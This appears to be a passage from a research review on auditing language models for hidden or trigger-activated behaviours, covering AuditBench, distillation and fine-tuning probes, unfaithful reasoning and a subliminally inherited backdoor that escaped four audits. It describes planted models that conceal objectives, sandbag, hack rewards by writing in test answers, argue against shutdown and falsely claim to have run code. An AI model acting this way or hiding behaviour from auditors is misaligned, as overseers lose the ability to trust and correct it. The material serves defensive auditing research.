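The researchers used the method to look for side effects of altering a model. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then replayed sentences about unrelated subjects with the same random numbers. These sentences should have stayed the same, but the typical edit distance was 10% to 15% of a sentence's length. The other kinds of alteration they tried caused larger changes. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the replayed versions placed it in Rome and the rest kept Paris. Some also changed other details, such as who founded the museum.

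Part of the distance may come from how the method matches random numbers to positions. If the altered model writes one extra word, every later random number applies to a different point in the sentence. The method therefore isolates the first change better than the ones that follow. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered random numbers to adjust how closely a new text resembles an existing one.

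### Whether the model writes down what its answer depended on

Reasoning can influence an answer without revealing why the model gave it, as the hidden hints showed. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint and checking whether the model acknowledges it in its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites an earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged only 39% of hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

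The same paper shows how much such figures depend on the counting method. It applied three classifiers to one set of reasoning texts. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful, a multi-stage procedure 82.6%, and a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge 69.7%. Two studies can therefore report figures about 13 percentage points apart even if the models behave identically. The paper recommends reporting a range from several classifiers.

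*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than comparable models without reasoning, but the study tested only one type of hint on one set of questions. It also describes a study that found reasoning was frequently unfaithful in natural settings too, where nobody had planted a hint. These results justify caution about any single reasoning text, but they don't establish a rate of unfaithfulness that applies across models and tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and calls for auditing methods that don't rely on it alone.

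### A test of how far to trust the written steps

To find out how much an auditor can learn from written reasoning, researchers would need to measure both how an influence reaches the answer and whether readers can detect it. They could give a current reasoning model the same questions with and without a sponsor's instruction and save the reasoning from both. They would then place each reasoning text after each prompt and measure how often the model recommends coffee.

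| Prompt | Reasoning written | Coffee, if the influence passes through the reasoning | Coffee, if it bypasses the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | With sponsor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No sponsor | With sponsor | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sponsor | Without sponsor | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No sponsor | Without sponsor | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Real results would probably fall between these two patterns. The researchers should average over many reasoning texts for each question, because a single text may be unusual. They should also include weak instructions and instructions to conceal the sponsor.

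People and monitoring models would also read the reasoning without the prompt or the answer and judge whether a sponsor had influenced it. Half the texts should come from runs with no sponsor, so that the researchers can report how many sponsored texts readers catch at a fixed false alarm rate. Readers should judge single texts and groups of 50 or 100 from the same assistant, since a bias too small to see in one text may show up across many.

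If readers caught nearly all the influences that passed through the reasoning, an auditor could rely on reading to find them and test the prompt's direct effect separately. If readers missed them, the auditor would need to resample the reasoning with and without the suspected instruction, even when every written step looked sound.

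## Finding trained-in behaviours whose trigger is unknown

An auditor can resample the drinks assistant's reasoning with and without a suspected instruction only if the prompt contains one. If the coffee company instead paid for training that planted a trigger, the prompt may contain nothing to remove, and the auditor doesn't know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

### The size of the search

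A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000.

That count applies only when the trigger is one exact sequence. Many triggers are broader conditions that countless prompts satisfy, such as a user claiming to work for a certain company. The difficulty then depends on how many of the tested prompts meet the condition and whether the auditor notices when one does.

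Suppose one question in a million contains the coffee company's trigger, which raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.4 to 0.7. Averaged over all questions, the probability rises by only 3 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor who counts recommendations would need about ten trillion answers before that rise reached two standard errors. About 3 million questions would probably include the trigger at least once, but the assistant would most likely answer "coffee", as it does for 40% of other questions, so the auditor would have no reason to investigate that answer. A behaviour that never occurs without the trigger, such as praise for an obscure brand, is easier to find because the auditor only needs to see it once.

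### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by counting. The auditor draws prompts from an altered distribution Q in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of [ P(x) / Q(x) ] × f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of prompt x in ordinary use, and f(x) is the probability that the model gives the output in question after x. Suppose a phrase that always triggers the output occurs in one in a billion ordinary prompts but one in a thousand altered prompts. Among 10,000 altered prompts, about ten contain the phrase. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁹, which is correct. Estimating this by ordinary sampling would require billions of prompts.

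The hard part is choosing Q without knowing the phrase. An auditor can start from ordinary prompts and keep any token change that makes the output slightly more probable, perhaps using the network's gradients to pick promising changes. This works if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. But if two of the three tokens do nothing without the third, the auditor can't tell when the search is close.

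Another approach extrapolates from ordinary prompts. The auditor records how far the output's logit falls below the leading token's, fits a curve to these gaps and uses its tail to estimate how often the output would become the most likely token. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve, this should happen in about 3 prompts in 10 million. But training can plant a trigger unrelated to the variation among ordinary prompts, and the fitted curve would then miss it. Both approaches also require the auditor to name the output in advance.

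### The hidden-objective game

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its objective of exploiting the way training scored its answers. Three of the four teams given the model found the objective. In the other example, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

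Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can play the game again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) cites success rates of about 13% for a single such agent and 42% when researchers combined the findings of several.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

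AuditBench extends the game to 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour, some with only examples of good concealment and others also with confessions marked as bad, a method called KTO. Combining these methods gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

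The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, set the model's system prompt and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then ran the audited model on all of them and returned the results. "Text completion" means giving the model raw text to continue, without marking it as a conversation. "User turns" means having the model write the user's next message. "Prefilling" means writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

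| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User turns, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or alter activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

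Success rates differed greatly between training methods. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so its average on the two groups trained on conversations was only about 31%. On the hardest group, whose training combined conversations with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Asking a model to continue raw text may work so well on the document-trained models because they learned their behaviour from text of that kind.

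Outputs helped reveal the trigger in the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. The model treated everyone else normally, so plain chat rarely exposed the flattery, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because training had taught it what usually accompanies the behaviour. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

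These results are good evidence that output tests can beat internal tools when this agent uses them, but weaker evidence about what the tools can reveal. Agents that had text completion without the helper never used text completion in two thirds of runs. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A feature dictionary for that model pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agents kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of this evidence.

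The benchmark also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because several behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop during a model's normal training.

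### What the auditor has been reading

An automated audit can also give different results for the same model depending on what is in the auditor's context. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, an open-source program. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, a target model responds, and judges score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The study used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, with about 20 audits for each pair and condition.

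The material given to the auditor made a large difference to scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could draw on a real codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum either way. When the auditor instead received transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

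The benchmark's abstract, which Slater and colleagues had included to explain the transcripts, produced most of that rise on its own, probably because it suggested ways to provoke the behaviour. The transcripts added little. The rise disappeared when they framed the same behaviour differently. Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours they tested, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

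The reason the codebase lowered the scores is less clear. Judges rated the scenarios as more realistic in the two pairs where reward hacking fell. The targets may cheat less in realistic settings, in which case the lower score is closer to the truth. Alternatively, the codebase may have restricted the auditor to a scenario that gave the target fewer chances to cheat. Either way, a low score from one configuration is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. An auditor should vary the configuration before relying on the result, just as they would vary the prompt.

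### Training the model a little and watching how fast it learns

Limited-parameter fine-tuning looks for a behaviour without looking for its trigger. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour needs only to learn to show it more widely, while a clean model has to learn the behaviour from the start. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this procedure:

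1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger in the prompts.
2. Train the model on them briefly, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of the trainable weights.
3. Have another model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable weights and divide the first score by the second.
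5. Compare the result with that of a model believed to be clean, or with the same model's result on an unrelated behaviour.

The difference between models disappears if p is so small that no model learns anything, or so large that every model learns the behaviour. The most useful values of p were mostly between 3% and 25%.

To test the method, Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control that was given the same prompts but always behaved well. The researchers made ten attempts to elicit the behaviours by prefilling answers or changing the model's role, but none distinguished the misbehaving models from the controls. Limited fine-tuning did so for all five pairs. When the researchers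 dropped the controls and compared each model's progress on five different behaviours, its progress on the behaviour it had been trained to show stood out in four cases. The exception was the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five models learned easily.

The method also separated all seven AuditBench models that Kane and colleagues tested, this time built on Qwen3-14B. The examples only had to be on a related topic. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But they had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their behaviour clearly on suitable prompts. The six they left out included the model with a subtle preference for Russia, which is closer to what an auditor would struggle with. The comparison model was the original Qwen3-14B, without the extra training,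 so some of the difference could come from that training rather than from the hidden behaviour.

A behaviour that nobody planted provides more encouraging evidence. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the model reached 64% of its full score for falsely claiming to have run code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

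Kane and colleagues say they have not established rates of missed cases or false alarms, and their samples are too small to do so. Even if all five purpose-built controls count as correctly cleared, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45%. It is also unclear how closely the examples must match the hidden behaviour.

For the drinks assistant, the auditor would write several hundred answers that push the coffee company's products, train the assistant on them, and see whether it learns the habit unusually fast. The auditor could confirm a suspicion this way without knowing the trigger, but wouldn't learn what the trigger is. The auditor would also need a separate set of examples for each suspected sponsor, and either the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model in this restricted way.

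### Questioning a student of the model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, and the student can also pick up the teacher's hidden traits, as in the owl experiment. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) use this to audit the teacher in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They hope the student will learn what the teacher is hiding before it learns to hide it.

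They used AuditBench models trained on documents as teachers and collected the models' answers to everyday requests. They then trained a student, the original Llama 3.3 70B, to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" The table gives the average share of answers that described the hidden behaviour, under three system prompts that differed in how strongly they encouraged disclosure. The teachers are those that learned concealment without KTO.

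| System prompt | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's fictional identity | 4% | 16% |
| Calls for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

The student figures come from the checkpoint with the highest rate, because some students began to conceal the behaviour as training went on. Prasanna and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on this choice.

The gain also helped an auditor that had no list of candidate behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read three answers to the direct questions and identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts for students and 38% for teachers.

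To measure false alarms, the researchers distilled a teacher with no planted behaviour and checked the student's answers for all 14 planted behaviours. For 12 of them, at most 1.5% of answers looked like a confession, even at the worst checkpoint. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking the user's emotional attachment, the figure was 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those behaviours. Most of these false confessions seem to come from the direct question, since 6.5% and 9% of the model's answers already looked like confessions before distillation. When pressed to name a goal, the model tended to invent one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model without the behaviour makes the same confession.

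The student does not seem to learn mainly from visible examples. Removing every answer that displayed the behaviour made no significant difference. One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on, a change that couldn't appear in the single-answer training data. Its student still described the behaviour in more than 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. The outputs must have carried information about the behaviour that a reader would be unlikely to see.

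The method needs little access to the audited service. It uses twenty probabilities per step, the most that any endpoint returned in the survey by Chauvin and colleagues, and a weaker version worked with text alone. Finding a suitable student is harder, because it has to be closely related to the teacher. With a smaller Llama model as the student, the rate under direct questioning was 18%, below the teachers' own 22%. For most commercial models, only the developer has a suitable earlier version.

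Prasanna and colleagues also had little success with teachers trained by KTO. Those teachers described their behaviour in 0.3% of answers, and their students described it in 7%. KTO may have taught the teachers to conceal the behaviour more thoroughly. The researchers think there is more support for another explanation, that these teachers no longer represented the behaviour in a form they could describe, so the students couldn't learn to describe it either. They mention backdoored models as another case where a model may lack information about its own behaviour. The method may therefore be weakest on the subject of this section, behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger occurs. It also remains untested on reasoning models and on models capable enough to recognise an audit.

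### When an inherited trait shows up in the probabilities

Madl finds that whether an auditor can detect an inherited trait depends on which part of the network carries it. In some experiments, a teacher model favoured a single token, such as "seven" or a brand name. A student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, with the favoured token excluded from training. The student's probability for that token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in one small model and 0.6 in another. For ten brand names, it reached 0.40 on average, roughly 2,500 times its starting value.

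The cause is the last layer's formula for a token's logit, wᵢ · h, which PILS also relies on. If training changes the hidden state h by Δ, every token's logit changes by wᵢ · Δ, including those of the excluded tokens. Suppose the weights of "seven" and "eight" have equal length and a cosine of 0.6. A change in h along the weights of "eight" that raises its logit by 5 also raises the logit of "seven" by 3. The teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "eight" and "nine", and the student comes to favour "seven" too by copying those probabilities.

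Madl tested this by removing the part of the favoured token's weights that it shared with its closest neighbours. The inherited preference dropped from about 0.5 to below 0.001, while the model's other predictions stayed the same. A random edit of the same size had no effect.

A trait of this kind is hard to predict before training but easy to find afterwards from output probabilities. The auditor looks for the token whose probability on neutral prompts has risen most, compared with students trained the same way from a teacher without the trait. Using 30 of these comparison students, this scan distinguished 60 affected students from unaffected ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), and the chosen threshold gave a false alarm rate of 6.7%. It worked even when the token's probability had risen to only 0.0002. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trait in advance, but must be able to train the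 comparison students.

The scan succeeds because this preference has no trigger and raises the probability of the same token on every neutral prompt. The coffee company could not hide a general preference for its brand name from such a scan, but it could hide one that appears only under a rare condition.

### A conditional behaviour that escaped four audits

Madl's second set of experiments used a teacher that agreed with users' false claims. A student that simply said "yes" more often would also agree with more false claims, so the measure subtracts any increase in agreement with true ones:

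transfer = rise in agreement with false claims − rise in agreement with true claims

Madl excluded words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from training, but the student, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. When Madl also excluded the neighbours of those words, this fell only to 59%, whereas the same step almost eliminated the single-token traits.

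To locate the behaviour, Madl swapped the output layers of the student and the original model. The student's body, meaning all the weights except the output layer, kept the behaviour with the original output layer. The original body with the student's output layer showed almost none of it. The behaviour was therefore in the body's computation rather than in the relations between output tokens.

Madl then built a backdoor of the same kind, using harmless requests. The teacher refused requests marked "restricted" unless a secret trigger was present. On a scale where the teacher scored 2.0, students scored between 1.90 and 1.99, so they inherited the backdoor almost completely. It escaped four kinds of audit:

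- A check before training compared the student's first update with the direction in which the teacher had changed. The signal was too weak to set a threshold.
- The scan for raised tokens flagged the student, but only because words of compliance had become more likely. It revealed neither the trigger nor the rule, and there was no single token to repair.
- An optimised prompt tried to make the student comply without the trigger. The backdoored Gemma model complied less readily than clean ones, scoring 0.31 against an average of 0.78. A backdoored Qwen model fell within the clean range.
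- A general edit that spreads out the output tokens' weights was meant to block unknown traits. It acts on the output layer, which this behaviour doesn't depend on, and at full strength it ruins the model.

"Escaped" slightly overstates two of these results. The scan did raise an alarm, and an auditor who treated unusual resistance as suspicious might have noticed the Gemma model. But the auditor could not have learned what was wrong from either the alarm or the resistance, and the Qwen result suggests that unusual resistance is an unreliable sign.

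Madl describes the finding as a failure of the audits tested, not proof that such behaviours are undetectable. The prompts used in distillation still contained the conditions that the behaviour responds to, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor can pass through wholly unrelated data. The models were small, the measure of sycophancy used about 20 facts, and the optimised prompt was one of many ways to search for the backdoor. Madl also couldn't identify what in the body carries most of the behaviour, which makes it hard to design a better test.

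### A benchmark that could decide the matter

None of these experiments measures how detection changes as a trigger becomes rarer. A benchmark could plant the same behaviours behind triggers that occur in one prompt in a hundred, in ten thousand and in a million. Some triggers should be specific phrases and others broader conditions, such as the user's employer. Half the models should have no planted behaviour but the same amount of extra training on harmless data, so that auditors can't succeed by detecting the training itself. The planted behaviours should come from several training methods, including the combination of conversations and KTO that defeated nearly every tool in AuditBench.

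One group of auditors would get text and token probabilities. Another would also get the weights, with permission to read activations and fine-tune the model. Both would have the same computing budget and would give one answer per model, which could be "nothing hidden". Because the background material an auditor reads can change the result, each audit should be repeated with several sets of it. Researchers would compare how many planted behaviours each group identified at a false alarm rate of, say, 5%. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 50% takes about 40 models with planted behaviours per group at each level of rarity.

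Output tests would be sufficient in practice if the first group identified most of the behaviours and did about as well as the second group however rare the triggers were. They would be insufficient if the first group's success fell towards 5% as triggers became rarer while the second group's did not. If both groups failed on the rarest triggers, access to the weights would not solve the problem either, and developers would have to rely on controlling who trains the model and what data they use. Even a perfect score for output tests would apply only to behaviours planted by ordinary training, because under the undetectability theorems a determined builder can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of outputs.
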